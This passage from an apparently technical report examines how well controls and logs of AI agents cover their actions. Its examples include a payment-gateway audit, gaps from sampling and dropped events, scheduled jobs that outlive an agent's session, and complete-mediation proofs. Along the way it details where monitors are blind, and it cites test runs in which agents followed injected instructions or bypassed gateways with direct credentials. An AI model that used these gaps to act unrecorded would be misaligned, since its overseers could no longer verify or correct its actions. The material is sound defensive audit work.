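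The comparison between harnesses was even narrower. The researchers ran all eight designs on a harness named Pi, but only the plain gateway on a second harness, OpenClaw. The counts matched, which is good evidence that a gateway works the same way in front of either harness. It is weak evidence about permission rules and in-process engines, because those designs rely on the harness's own code to do the checking, so differences between harnesses could matter most there.

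### Breadth against meaning

A kernel control can cover the most routes an agent can act through, but it has the least information about what each action was for. A gateway receives the content of each tool request. The harness's permission check has the tool's name, the arguments and the context of the session. A kernel control has file paths, network addresses and the history of each process, but nothing that links an operation to a tool call or session. Its records also include activity from programs unrelated to the agent.

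The better record for an audit depends on the claim being checked. An auditor needs the kernel record to find out whether the invoice agent's machine contacted any host other than the gateway. That record would be little help in checking whether the agent paid the right supplier the right amount, even if it listed thousands of connections. For that, the auditor needs the gateway's log or the harness's trace.

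Records made closer to the model also have limits. Microsoft says its toolkit's log records actions, not outcomes. In the invoice example, a gateway entry reading "allow" would show that a request met the rules, but only the bank's reply would show that money moved.

Network controls also tend to cover many programs but show little of what each one does. Anthropic documents a sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code, whose restrictions apply to every program that a shell command starts. The sandbox's built-in network proxy allows or blocks connections by host name and does not inspect encrypted content, so a record made there could show which host a program asked for, but not what the program sent.

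Zheng and colleagues show that a kernel control such as ActPlane can fail to stop unsafe operations because it cannot tell what an agent's actions mean. They ran an agent on 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, with rules that a model had generated from the task descriptions. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. With ActPlane, the unsafe operation still went ahead in 28 of those.

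The harm in those 28 cases was in a chat message, the content of a file, or a change inside a service such as a database. ActPlane may record that the agent wrote a file, but not the file's contents. Its hooks don't reach changes inside a service. A payment is one such change, since the effect that matters happens in the bank's systems.

Some tools try to restore the meaning that kernel records lack by joining them to the agent's exchanges with its model. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses three signals to do this: whether a process descends from the agent, whether an event follows a model response within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether names or commands in the response reappear in the system call. In one test, where an agent followed a hidden instruction on a web page, the join reduced 521 recorded events to 37.

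An auditor can read 37 events in a few minutes, but must then trust both the recording and the matching. The timing signal is useless for a job that runs hours later. AgentLoupe, which labels system calls with the exchange that led to them, avoids this problem by attaching its labels to files and connections inside the kernel. But Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often a label is missing or wrong, so an auditor could not give an error rate for the links.

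*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) holds a system call before it takes effect. If neither a fixed rule nor an earlier decision settles whether to allow it, a language model judges the system call using the agent's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for making that tool call. Across 340 attacks on coding agents, the attack success rate fell from 99.41% without a defence to 10.59% with the system. On tasks without an attack, it added an average of 47 seconds and less than half a cent in model costs.

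These figures measure prevention, not the quality of a record, but they show that a firm can check a broad range of actions at one point with some of the harness's context. Many firms could accept the overhead for high-stakes work.

### What "checked" means for a subprocess

The table marks subprocesses as checked under all three harness designs, but in the runs of those designs, every action that started a process bypassed the control. Both can be true if the replayed process starts did not come through a tool call. They were probably among the harness's direct operations, since subprocess execution is not one of the four paths the workload exercised. If so, no run tested the table's entry for subprocesses.

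The entry overstates what the harness can check even when a tool call starts the subprocess. *guardscope* treats such a subprocess as covered by the check on the call if the subprocess finishes before the call returns. But the harness can check only the command, and `python convert_invoices.py` doesn't show what the script will do.

The list of paths also treats a connection that a subprocess opens as a direct network connection, which bypasses harness checks. One row of the table could therefore count the conversion script as checked while another counts its connection to an outside host as bypassing those checks.

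To evaluate their system, ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues built 190 short records of coding work, 114 of which contained a violation. The violation came from a direct tool call, a script, or an effect behind a harmless-looking entry point. Three systems that check tool calls detected 34% to 40% of the violations, while ActPlane detected 77.2%. The three systems almost never produced a correct outcome on the records with a harmless-looking entry point.

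Most of ActPlane's misses came from rules that were too narrow, not from a lack of coverage. After a model revised the rules once, using evidence from the missed cases, detection rose to 94.7%. The tool-call checks were harder to fix, because no rule about tool calls can match an effect that doesn't appear in the call.

Joos and Pradel describe a tool that checks a code change, as advertised, but also deletes a system file. Two defences that rely on the prompt and the tool calls let the tool run because neither the call nor its output showed the deletion. A third prevented the harm only because it blocked 31 of 39 harmless tool calls, so the agent never reached the harmful one. An auditor should read "subprocess: checked" to mean only that the harness checked the command.

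The table may be too strict about the harness's direct operations. *guardscope* marks them as bypassing harness checks and gives Claude Code's built-in tools for reading, writing and editing files as an example. But Anthropic's documentation states that these tools follow permission rules. A University of Vermont guide adds that the same rules apply to shell commands before they run.

*guardscope* describes this path inconsistently. In one place it states that the path has no dispatch for the harness to inspect, and in another that a tool call exists. For a harness that checks its own file tools, part of the path belongs in the "checked" column, so the claim that five paths escape every check below the kernel is too strong.

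The same file can also fall under different controls depending on the route an agent takes to it. Claude Code's sandbox, which is off by default, applies to shell commands and the processes they start, but not to the built-in file tools. The University of Vermont warns that a control on one route doesn't automatically cover the other. If a firm states that it "controls access to customer files", the auditor should ask which control applies to each route and whether it is on.

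### Whether combining controls adds coverage

*guardscope* concludes that combining controls adds information about actions but no coverage. The table implies this for the paths that bypass every design below the kernel. If none of those controls checks a background process, running them together won't check it either.

The conclusion conflicts with the rest of the table if it is read as a general statement. A plain gateway is certain to check one path, or five if the harness's permission rules are added.

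The table also seems to undercount the paths that harness permissions combined with a gateway can check. For this design, *guardscope* marks nested tool calls and other requests to a tool server as bypassed. But a plain gateway can check nested calls that pass through it, and can sometimes check the other requests. Adding a permission check inside the harness doesn't stop the gateway from checking traffic that still reaches it, so both entries should read "depends". This could add two more paths to the five.

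Combining controls adds more coverage when one of them is in the kernel. In the test runs, harness permissions with a gateway checked only the seven tool calls, and ActPlane, the kernel control, checked seven of the other eight actions, so together they checked 14 of the 15.

The figure of 14 is the sum of separate runs, because nobody ran the two controls together. There is little reason to expect a very different total from a joint run, since each run replayed the same actions and the two sets of checked actions don't overlap. A network block like the one in the stricter gateway designs would have prevented the remaining action. *guardscope* itself recommends combining harness checks with kernel-level monitoring, which makes sense only if the claim about coverage is limited to controls below the kernel.

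Of the 14 actions, the seven tool calls would have entries with names and arguments, while the other seven would have only paths, addresses and process histories, which are less useful to an auditor. Combining the controls closes most of the gap in coverage, but doesn't by itself show what a process in the kernel record was doing for the agent.

### How far the kernel record can serve as ground truth

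*guardscope* uses Tracee's record to determine what happened in each run. Tracee doesn't identify the tool call behind an operation, so for tool calls the researchers matched its entries to the control's own records. The reference is therefore not fully independent of the control under test. The researchers reduced this risk by sending identifiers with the requests, which lets them detect a control that reports a false one.

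Identifying the other actions relied on a test environment in which each action had its own known target, so an entry for that target could only have come from that action. A working firm doesn't have a separate target for each action. Its agent may open the same files and contact the same hosts as staff and other programs, and the sensor can't distinguish the agent's processes from unrelated ones.

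Tracee also records no content, and auditors can't use it to settle disputes about tools that change only memory. Such tools are the only path that harness checks cover and the kernel position can't. The workload included no memory-only tools, so this gap did not affect the published counts.

When a control reported that it had denied an action, the researchers checked that the action's usual entries were missing from Tracee's record. The missing entries are better evidence than a clean log only because the researchers knew which entries the action leaves when it takes place, and because each run required a report that the sensor was working.

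The researchers could also recognise a bypass because they had chosen all 15 actions in advance. A firm that installs the same sensor next to its agent gets a second record to compare with the gateway's log, but not a complete list of what the agent did.

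## How records go missing on a monitored route

A recording point can be in the right place and still fail to record an action that passes through it. Someone may have switched it off, set it to keep only one trace in twenty, or given it a buffer too small for heavy traffic. Or the entry may exist but omit the effect that matters or fail to identify the agent. Some of these gaps are visible in the record, but others look the same as a period of low activity.

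### Recording that is switched off

Many programs produce traces with OpenTelemetry, an open standard with software libraries for recording what a program does. Depending on their settings, those libraries may record nothing. According to Anthropic, Claude Code sends no telemetry until the operator turns it on and chooses at least one exporter, the component that sends records to storage. Because traces are still a beta feature, the operator must turn them on separately. A firm that doesn't will get log events for prompts and tool results but no traces, and could easily mistake this for a working installation.

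OpenTelemetry itself records by default, but its *Environment Variable Specification* includes a single setting that replaces the whole library with a version that does nothing. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* describes a feature, still in development, that can disable recording for individual components. If an agent's model calls and tool calls came from different components, its traces could then include the model calls but not the tool calls.

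When recording is off entirely, the record is empty, just as it would be if the agent had no work. The invoice firm would probably notice, because its agent pays invoices most weekdays. But if an agent runs only twice a month, nobody would find three weeks without records strange.

Reading the settings helps, but some of them may have no effect. OpenTelemetry is developing a configuration file that, when present, makes the library ignore every environment variable the file doesn't refer to, so an auditor who inspects only the variables could be misled. A live test is more reliable. Anthropic suggests checking storage for the session count that Claude Code sends when a session starts, or submitting a prompt and looking for the matching event. Either check proves only that recording worked at that moment. If the firm runs a known test task every day, a missing test entry dates the gap to within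 a day.

Recording can also start late or stop early by design. Bühler and colleagues start their monitor after the last preparation step and stop it before they collect the results, so the trace has no entries for installing software or copying out files. That is reasonable in their tests, where the test system performs those steps. If a firm's agent installed its own software, the same recording window would leave out some of the agent's actions, and the trace would not show that they were missing.

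### Sampling

Sampling means keeping only some traces, usually to save money. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes two methods. In head sampling, the decision whether to keep a trace is made as early as possible, typically from the trace's identifier and a chosen percentage, so whole traces are kept at a steady rate such as 5%. In tail sampling, the decision is made after all or most of the trace's spans have arrived, so the operator can, for example, keep every trace that contains an error.

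OpenTelemetry notes that in high-volume systems, a sample of 1% or less can very accurately represent the rest. That works for measures such as average response time, but not for checking that every payment met the rules, since a single bad payment would refute that claim. Suppose the invoice agent completed 2,000 runs in March and one of them paid an unlisted supplier. With 5% head sampling, there is a 95% chance that no trace of that run exists. Even if 20 runs had included such a payment, there would be a 36% chance that the sample missed them all.

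Tail sampling isn't necessarily better here. A payment to the wrong supplier normally goes through quickly and without an error, so a rule that keeps errors and slow runs would not keep it. The firm would need a rule that keeps every trace with a call to `pay_invoice`. Such a rule is easy to write for a known tool, but the firm can't write one in advance for everything a shell command might do.

An agent's own settings may not reveal that its traces are sampled. OpenTelemetry's default sampler keeps every trace that starts in the program itself. If another program started the trace, the sampler follows that program's decision. Suppose a workflow service that keeps 5% of its traces hands invoices to the agent. The agent then exports traces for only those 5% of jobs, although it is configured as "always on". An auditor therefore needs the sampling settings of every program that can start the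 agent.

Auditors can sometimes estimate how many traces a sampler dropped. OpenTelemetry's newer probability sampler, which is still in development, takes a 56-bit random number R, usually from the end of the trace's identifier, and keeps the trace if R is at least a threshold T. For a 5% sampling rate, T is 95% of the way up the range. The sampler should write T into each trace it keeps, so an auditor who finds 100 traces with that threshold can estimate that there were about 2,000 before sampling.

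Because the rule is fixed, it can also separate sampling from other causes. If the gateway's log includes trace identifiers, the auditor can work out which traces the sampler should have kept:

```
gateway log              R against T     trace store
g-5512   trace 7c1e      above           present
g-5513   trace 90b2      below           absent, as expected
g-5514   trace e417      above           absent, unexplained
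```

Sampling explains why the second trace is missing, but not the third. This check works poorly with OpenTelemetry's older ratio sampler, which the project is phasing out, because nobody specified its exact algorithm, so one version may keep a trace that another drops.

A firm can also count the records it doesn't keep. OpenTelemetry has an option that passes every span to the program's internal processors while exporting only the sampled ones. The firm could then report that the agent made 1,950 payment calls in March and that the firm kept traces for 97 of them. The auditor would have no details of the other 1,853 calls but would know how many there were.

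For most agents, the simplest answer is not to sample. OpenTelemetry advises considering sampling at about 1,000 traces a second or more, far more than an accounts department produces, and suggests avoiding it where regulation prohibits dropping data. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* recommends not sampling when tracing language model and agent calls. That conflicts with Srikumar and Nguyen's advice to log selectively, though they make an exception for high stakes, which would cover payments.

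### Events dropped under load

A kernel-level sensor usually has a part inside the kernel that captures system calls as events and a program outside the kernel that reads those events from a buffer of limited size. If events arrive faster than the program can read them, the buffer fills and the sensor loses some of them, while the agent's operations continue as usual.

Falco, an open-source sensor, checks once a second for events it failed to put in the buffer. Its version 0.35 documentation, *Actions For Dropped System Call Events*, lists four responses: do nothing, write a log message, raise an alert, or shut down. The sample message reports one dropped system call against a count of 1,181 events. Shutting down makes the gap obvious but ends all recording until someone restarts the sensor. If the operator chose to do nothing, Falco writes no message about the loss.

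Messages about dropped events may also have a threshold. In a copy of an older Falco configuration file, drops must exceed 10% of the last second's events to trigger a message, so a steady loss of 5% would go unreported. Settings vary between versions, so an auditor should ask for the settings in force during the audit period.

According to Falco, a firm can accept losing 1% to 2% of events on its busiest servers, though Falco cautions that its figures come from users. The sample readout on the same page comes from a machine with 96 processors that handled about 93,500 events a second and dropped none. At that rate, a 1% loss would be about 935 events a second. That may be acceptable for detecting a long-running intrusion, which leaves many events, but a script needs only one connection to send a file out, and the record of that connection could be among those lost.

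Falco keeps a running total of dropped events for each broad category, such as program starts, file opens and connections. If an auditor has readings from the first and last day of March and the connection total is the same in both, Falco probably didn't lose any connection events to a full buffer between them. If the total rose by 40, the auditor knows that about 40 connection events are missing but not which programs they came from. Losing a program's start event can also make the remaining entries less reliable, because Falco uses these events to track which processes are running.

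Tetragon, another kernel-level sensor, counts events that the kernel failed to send and events dropped because a listener's buffer was full. But according to Tetragon's 2024 documentation, the server that publishes its metrics is disabled by default. If nobody enabled it, the auditor may find no history of the losses.

Traces can lose entries in the same way. By default, OpenTelemetry holds up to 2,048 finished spans in a queue and exports them in batches. The C++ version drops spans once the queue is full, according to OpenTelemetry's *Struct BatchSpanProcessorOptions*. The Go version does the same unless the operator sets it to block instead, according to a comment in Debian's *batch_span_processor.go*. A single agent that calls its model every few seconds is unlikely to fill the queue, but many agents sharing one process might, especially if the storage service responds slowly.

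A missing span is noticeable in a trace only if another span lists it as its parent. In the invoice agent's trace, the call to `pay_invoice` has no child spans, so the span for a payment could disappear and the trace would still look complete. OpenSearch's *Batching & Performance* tells operators to look for dropped spans in the counters of the collector, the program that gathers traces for storage. An auditor who receives only the exported traces doesn't have those counters.

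If a sensor numbers each event before trying to deliver it, a lost event leaves a gap in the record, such as a jump from 4,117 to 4,119. Apple's Endpoint Security system, which reports events to security programs, puts sequence numbers on its messages. In a forum question, *EndpointSecurity and events dropping*, a developer links those numbers to drops that happen when the "kernel generated more events than the client could handle". A payment that bypasses the recording point, as in Nandi and colleagues' simulation, leaves no gap in the numbers.

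Some tools mark the entries they shorten. AgentLoupe captures at most about 128 KiB of each encrypted message and flags any it truncates. OpenTelemetry limits a span to 128 attributes by default, and its libraries must provide a count of any they discard. With such a count, an auditor can tell that a span is incomplete instead of assuming it contains everything.

### Effects that a tool's reply leaves out

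A transcript can contain every tool call and every reply and still omit what a tool did. Ji, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*, measured how often this happened with known flaws in open-source software that agents' tools depend on. They assembled 52 cases from 49 projects, built an input and an environment to trigger each flaw, and recorded the complete agent task at every layer. In 51 cases the flaw had a security effect, such as reading a file outside the permitted directory.

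The researchers then followed each effect from the software where it happened towards the model:

| Furthest point the effect reached | Effects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The text that the model reads | 32 | 62.7% |
| The tool's reply, but not the model | 15 | 29.4% |
| The running software, but not the tool's reply | 4 | 7.8% |

The model's transcript contained no sign of 19 of the 51 effects (37%), so a monitor that reads only the transcript would have missed them. In nine of these cases, the harness removed or replaced text in the tool's reply before passing it on. In six, the harness converted an image or other attached data into a form that no longer preserved the effect. In the remaining four, the tool's reply never contained any sign of the effect.

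A simple improvement would be for the harness to store each reply as it arrives, before redacting or converting anything. The record would then include some sign of all but the last four effects. It would also contain data that the firm had good reason to keep from the model, such as passwords, so the firm would have to restrict who can read the log. Redaction that leaves a placeholder at least shows that something is missing, which a reader couldn't tell if a sentence were removed and the reply still looked ordinary.

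Ji and colleagues chose flaws and inputs that would produce effects, and they don't estimate how often normal work triggers such flaws, so the 37% is not an estimate of what transcripts miss in daily use. The figure may also make transcripts look more useful to a monitor than they are. The researchers knew what to look for, and they counted an effect as reaching the model if they could identify it in the text. A monitor without that knowledge could miss the effect in the same text.

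Better instruments help but are not always right. Ji and colleagues built OSCAR, a tool that runs the same task on the flawed and repaired versions of the software and compares detailed records of both runs. In a separate test, it correctly located the furthest point in 24 of 28 cases. The comparison needs a known flaw with a published repair, so a firm could use it to investigate a suspected incident but not to monitor everything its agents do.

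### Actions that outlive the monitored process

An agent can cause actions that happen after its run has ended. If the invoice agent schedules its conversion script for 2 a.m., the operating system's scheduler will start the script, and the agent may no longer be running. Bao and colleagues explain that many monitors lose the connection because they decide what belongs to the agent by following its process tree, which is the agent's process and every process descended from it. The scheduler is outside that tree, so whatever it starts is outside too. The delay also prevents monitors from matching the script to the agent by time.

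Bao and colleagues compared what different monitors would retain of an attack in which an agent scheduled a job that later connected to an outside host:

| Monitor | When the agent creates the job | When the job runs | Link between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace from the agent's framework | model exchange and tool call | nothing | none |
| Kernel-level sensor that tracks files | file changes | process and connection | to the agent's process, but not to a particular exchange |
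| AgentSight | model exchange and file changes | nothing, because the job is outside the process tree | none |
| AgentLoupe | model exchange and file changes | process and connection | to the exchange that led to the job |

AgentLoupe keeps the link because its labels stay on the files the agent wrote. When the scheduler opens and runs the agent's script an hour later, the new process and its network connection inherit the script's label. In the test, AgentLoupe used these labels to trace the connection to the original request among 165 log entries.

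In a second test, which had no scheduler, an agent in one session wrote a harmful instruction into a file that later sessions load at startup. A later session then ran the command in response to an ordinary request. A trace of that session alone would show the command but not its source. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

Bao and colleagues call this coverage complete, which is too strong a claim to base on two case studies they designed themselves. The labels also exist only in the kernel of one machine. If the bank let the invoice agent set up a monthly payment, the gateway would log the request once. The bank would then pay every month without another request, and no label on the firm's machine could cover those payments.

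Unlike most gaps, this one usually leaves a clue, because the trace may contain the step that created the job. An auditor can list every scheduled job and standing instruction the agent created and ask for evidence of what each one did. If a script created the job, the trace won't show that step, because it omits what scripts do. Some set-ups avoid the problem on the agent's own machine. Bühler and colleagues, for example, shut down the whole environment after each run, so no job remains there to run later.

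### Records that fit more than one agent

Sometimes the record of an action is complete except for who took it. Suppose a clerk and two agents all use the account `ap-agent` to reach the gateway. Each payment appears in the log with the right supplier and amount, but every entry shows the same client. An auditor can then use the log to support claims about all payments made through the account, but not about those made by a particular agent. An auditor who ignores this may blame an agent for the clerk's mistake, or the reverse.

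The log does not show that the account is shared, since `ap-agent` looks like an ordinary account name. The auditor has to find out who holds the account's credentials. The same problem arises when an agent runs under its user's account, because a kernel-level sensor records the actions of both under the user's name.

A missing agent name is easier to spot than a duplicated one. According to OpenTelemetry's *General SDK Configuration*, records from a program with no configured name carry the label `unknown_service`. If three agents run without names, their traces all end up under that label, and an auditor can count the affected traces. A configured name doesn't prove which agent produced a record, because an operator may copy one agent's configuration to a second and forget to change the name. The two agents' records are then merged without any sign that this has happened.

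Giving each agent its own credentials solves most of this, if the gateway takes the agent's name from the credentials and not from a field the agent fills in. To separate two tasks that one agent ran at the same time, each entry would also need a task identifier.

### Agents missing from the inventory

An agent missing from the firm's list may have no monitor. A team might connect a new agent to the payment system for a trial and forget to tell the people who run the monitoring. The logs of the listed agents would look the same as before, and the firm could truthfully report that it monitors every agent on its list.

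Published figures don't show how often records go missing on monitored routes. New Relic's *$1.8 Million Per Hour* (2026) reports that half of financial services companies use AI monitoring, up six percentage points from a year earlier. New Relic sells monitoring software, so it has an interest in how firms see the problem. The figure also counts companies rather than agents, so a bank that monitors one of its ten agents could count as using AI monitoring, while a company with no AI to monitor would count as not using it.

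To find an unlisted agent, an auditor has to start from records kept for other purposes rather than the listed agents' logs. These include the model provider's bill, the list of credentials that can reach the payment gateway, and network logs of connections to model providers. If the bill shows four active keys and the inventory has three agents, someone has to explain the fourth key. Traces labelled `unknown_service` are also worth following up, since an agent set up in a hurry may be both unnamed and unlisted.

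## Complete mediation, or leaving the agent no other route

A firm can repair every gap on the routes it monitors and still not know whether its agent used another route. To rule out other routes, the firm has to limit what the agent can do. Suppose the invoice agent can pay a supplier only through the gateway, and the gateway saves an entry before it lets any payment go ahead. Every payment the agent makes then has an entry, so if all the entries for March follow the rules, so do all the agent's payments for that month. The auditor then has to establish that the agent has no route to the bank except through the gateway.

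### The reference monitor

A reference monitor is a component that checks every attempt to use a protected resource. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report written for the US Air Force, set out the idea. Programs must be unable to bypass the monitor or tamper with it, and it must be small enough for someone to verify that it works.

The invoice firm's gateway could fail any of these conditions. If the agent can use the shell tool to pay through the bank directly, it can bypass the gateway. If the agent can edit the file that holds the payment rules, it can tamper with the check. And if the gateway is half a million lines of code, nobody can be confident that it meets the first two conditions.

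The first condition is usually called complete mediation, a name Saltzer and Schroeder gave it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The principle requires checking authority on every access to every object, including during startup, recovery and maintenance. It also requires a reliable way to identify who made each request, which an account shared by a clerk and two agents doesn't provide. Saltzer and Schroeder advise caution about reusing the result of an earlier check, because the requester's authority may have changed.

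A rule in an agent's prompt cannot enforce complete mediation. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that the rule reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it is supposed to control, so that text can override it. The check must sit outside the model and cover every path the agent can take.

Software can also skip a check that has crashed. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes an agent system that ignores errors in its add-on checks, so that a faulty one cannot block all outgoing messages. If a check signalled a violation by raising an error, the message would go out anyway. The proposed monitor blocks the message if an enforcing check crashes. An auditor should ask what the firm's gateway does with a payment when the rule check crashes.

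### How a journal can cover every payment

Nandi and colleagues prove what complete mediation makes possible for TrustBound, their payment service. It follows three rules:

1. **Record before granting.** The service saves an entry for a payment in its journal before giving that payment any authority to go ahead.
2. **Fence.** To close a period, the service stops adding entries and granting authority. Payments that already have authority can still go through.
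3. **Discharge.** For each entry, the service establishes that the payment has happened or can no longer happen. A timeout, a stopped agent or a request to cancel is not enough.

The proof uses a model with three main lists: J, the payments in the journal; R, the payments with unused authority; and E, the payments that have happened. All three start empty, and only five kinds of step can change the model.

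| Step | When it is possible | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Record a payment | Before the fence, if it is not yet in J | It joins J |
| Grant authority | Before the fence, if it is in J and has had no earlier grant | It joins R |
| Deliver the payment | If it is in R | It moves from R to E |
| Cancel the payment | At any time | It leaves R |
| Fence | At any time | Recording and granting stop |

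A payment can enter R only if it is already in J, and it can enter E only from R. Every payment in R or E is therefore also in J, whatever order the steps come in. After the fence, J cannot change. If no payment in J has unused authority, R is empty, and without authority no further payment can happen. If the service also has a true outcome for every entry in J, the entries with the outcome "paid" are exactly the payments in E.

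Suppose the invoice firm wants to close its March books and has two payments in its journal. The bank has confirmed €1,840 to S-118, but its reply about €610 to another supplier was lost. After the fence, the €610 payment may still be waiting at the bank, so the firm cannot close its books. An hour later the bank makes the payment. No further payment is now possible, but the gateway still has no record of whether the €610 left the account. It has to query the bank before it can account for both payments.

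Ordinary tracing can lose the entry for a payment that has already gone through. If the service saves the entry before authorizing the payment, it never authorizes a payment that has no saved entry.

### What the proof assumes

Nandi and colleagues state five assumptions, A1 to A5, and list the evidence a real deployment would still need for each. The last column applies them to the invoice firm.

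| Assumption | Requirement | What the invoice firm would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| A1, request-only agents | Agents can send requests but cannot reach the service's host, keys, journal or administrative controls | The agent cannot read or change anything on the gateway |
| A2, complete mediation | Every route that can produce a payment in scope passes through the service | Every credential, bank interface, staff member and recovery procedure that can pay goes through the gateway |
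| A3, durable ordering | Recording comes before granting, the fence applies to both, and saved entries stay saved | Entries survive a crash or power cut |
| A4, truthful outcomes | Each outcome belongs to the right payment, and a finished or cancelled payment cannot happen later | The bank's confirmations are accurate and final |
| A5, faithful export | The auditor receives the real journal and true outcomes | The firm hands over the whole journal for the period |

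Without A2, the journal no longer covers every payment. Nandi and colleagues give a counterexample in which a payment happens outside the five steps. E then contains a payment that J doesn't, but the journal is unchanged, so no evidence based on it can reveal the extra payment.

The researchers also removed eight other premises from their proofs, one at a time. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, rejected all eight altered proofs. This shows that the original proofs used those premises, though a different proof might not need all of them. The counterexample for A2 is stronger evidence because it shows that the conclusion can be false without A2.

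A1 is easy to break by accident. An early prototype captured 200 test cents on the test system of Stripe, a payment company, while handling a lost reply and a duplicate request. But the client ran under the same operating-system user as the payment service and could read the service's key and journal, so Nandi and colleagues don't treat the run as evidence of complete coverage. The invoice firm would have the same problem if its gateway ran on the agent's machine under the agent's account.

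The theorem covers a single payment path on which each entry can produce at most one payment. Partial captures and refunds would need a richer model. Lean checked six recorded histories of the later service against the model and accepted all six, but those runs used a simulated payment provider. They don't show that a real bank would meet A4 or that a real firm would meet A2.

### Isolating the agent

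*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) states more precisely what it means for an agent to have no other way to act. In this design, a program called the Airlock controls the closed environment where the agent runs. Every tool call must come with a mathematical proof that it respects agreed limits, such as a budget, and the Airlock makes the call only if the proof is correct.

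The guarantee covers hostile agents, so it cannot depend on how the agent chooses to behave. It depends instead on an assumption about isolation, which has three parts:

- Apart from the calls the Airlock runs, nothing the agent does changes the outside world, the Airlock's picture of it, or a tool that is running.
- A running tool receives nothing from the agent except the input fixed at the start of the call.
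- What happens during the call doesn't depend on what the agent is computing.

"The agent" here includes every process that runs for it, such as the invoice agent's conversion script. Under this assumption, Ciliberto and colleagues prove that anything that can happen during a tool call could also happen if none of the agent's processes were running. Engineers can then analyse each tool once, without the agent, and rely on the result for any agent.

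The payment example shows what happens if isolation fails. Before requesting an instruction from a payment provider, the Airlock reserves the maximum amount in its own ledger. The amount charged never exceeds the limit on the instruction, which never exceeds the amount reserved. Total charges therefore stay within the budget as long as total reservations do.

An agent with its own payment credential could create a charge that has no reservation. The ledger would still show a total within the budget, although the real total might exceed it. The practical remedy is to restrict the agent's access. If engineers instead allow in their analysis for anything the agent might do, and that always includes breaking the budget, no call can be proved safe and the Airlock has to refuse them all.

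Isolation is sufficient for the guarantee, but Ciliberto and colleagues note that it isn't necessary. An agent can keep direct access to a service if the analysis already allows for everything the agent could do there. A read-only list of exchange rates might be one such service.

Isolating the agent also doesn't restrict anyone else. If a clerk can pay from the same account, isolation supports the claim that every payment the agent made passed through the gateway, but not the claim that every payment from the account did. To support the second claim, the firm has to control the account itself, an arrangement Ciliberto and colleagues call custody.

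### Checking authority when the action takes effect

Sending every payment through the gateway is not enough if the gateway relies on out-of-date rules. Suppose the invoice agent starts work on a batch at 10:30 and the firm removes S-118 from the approved list at 11:00. If the gateway relied on a check made at 10:30, it would allow a payment to S-118 at 11:15 that breaks the current rules.

Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, suggests that agents should only propose actions, leaving a central service to approve or reject them. When a proposal arrives, the service compares the policies, facts and software versions behind it with the current ones. If something relevant has changed, the service rejects the proposal and the agent starts again. Otherwise, the service checks the proposal against the current rules and, if it passes, saves the approval together with the command to act. An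 auditor can then treat an approval as evidence that the action met the rules in force at the time of approval, whatever the agent had read earlier.

*Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that can also hold an action and decide later. It can apply a file change to a copy that only the agent sees, and release the change once it has more information. Messages to outside parties and most payments cannot be reversed once sent, so the monitor has to check them first.

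Salas calls complete mediation the strongest precondition in the paper and tests what happens without it. When every action went through the central service, its records contained 18 commands and the outside system carried out 18 actions. In a second run, eight more actions were made with a direct credential. The outside system carried out 26 actions, but the service's records still contained 18 commands and remained consistent with one another.

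A third run repeated the bypass but compared the service's records with a separate journal kept by the outside system. The comparison found all eight extra actions within about 61 to 130 milliseconds and raised no false alarms when every action went through the service. But Salas built that journal to be complete, and an action missing from both records would have stayed hidden. The comparison also detected the actions only after they had happened, too late to stop them. A firm that cannot close a route should make this comparison but should not treat it as a substitute for closing the route.

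Some firms cannot send everything through one central service, for example because a site must keep working while disconnected. For these firms, Salas recommends giving local gateways as little authority as possible, since each one adds its own ways to fail. In one test, a local gateway with a faulty clock allowed an action about 26 milliseconds too early.

### Closing the other routes in practice

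The firm should start by giving the gateway the only credential that can pay from the account, and storing it where the agent and its shell commands cannot read it. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), the systems the agent is trying to change also reject every credential except the broker's. This is safer than only hiding the broker's credential, because it disables any old or duplicate credential the firm has forgotten.

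A research design can state this condition clearly and still fail to meet it. *ZeroGate* (2026) lists retries, alternate credentials, shell subprocesses and background workers among the routes that a real deployment must cover. It also acknowledges that its own interface would not stop an attacker who holds the access token. The service that carries out actions checks details the caller supplies, but doesn't independently confirm that the gate saved an approval.

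Next, the firm should deny the agent network access by default and allow only the connections it needs. Saltzer and Schroeder give a good reason for denying by default. A mistake in a list of permitted connections usually stops something legitimate from working, which people notice, while a mistake in a list of forbidden connections leaves open a route that may go unnoticed in normal use.

Khan ran five agent frameworks in an isolated network where the proposed gate was the only reachable exit. When a tool that was not connected to the gate tried to contact an outside address, the kernel blocked the connection. Khan also describes a version that blocks connections through kernel hooks, with a second filter because one type of request might bypass those hooks on some kernels.

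The firm then has to test that forbidden actions fail. Everyday use is a poor test because, as Saltzer and Schroeder point out, people don't normally try routes they aren't supposed to use. According to *ZeroGate*, running the gateway in a mode that only records what it would have refused can reveal missing connections to the gateway but cannot show that the gateway prevents anything.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) pairs each kind of side effect, such as changing files or calling a network service, with a check that other ways of producing it are closed. If a deployment leaves one open, the paper withdraws its claim for that route. The invoice firm could keep a similar record:

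```
2 March   gateway configuration 14   agent environment 31

from                request                              expected   result
agent environment   connect to the bank                  refused    refused
gateway host        connect to the bank                  accepted   accepted
gateway host        pay EUR 1 with the agent's own key   refused    refused
gateway host        pay EUR 1 with the gateway's key     accepted   accepted
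```

The accepted requests are included because a request can fail for an unrelated reason, such as a mistyped address or an outage at the bank. If the same request succeeds from the gateway host, the network block is the likely reason it failed from the agent's environment. The third line tests whether the bank would reject the agent's key if the network block failed.

### Whether anyone can show that there is no other route

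"There is no other route to the bank" and "there was no hidden payment" are both claims that something doesn't exist, so a sceptic could object that the firm has replaced one claim it cannot prove with another. Saltzer and Schroeder recognised this difficulty. They wrote that preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, and that proving it has been met means showing that the designers anticipated every possible threat.

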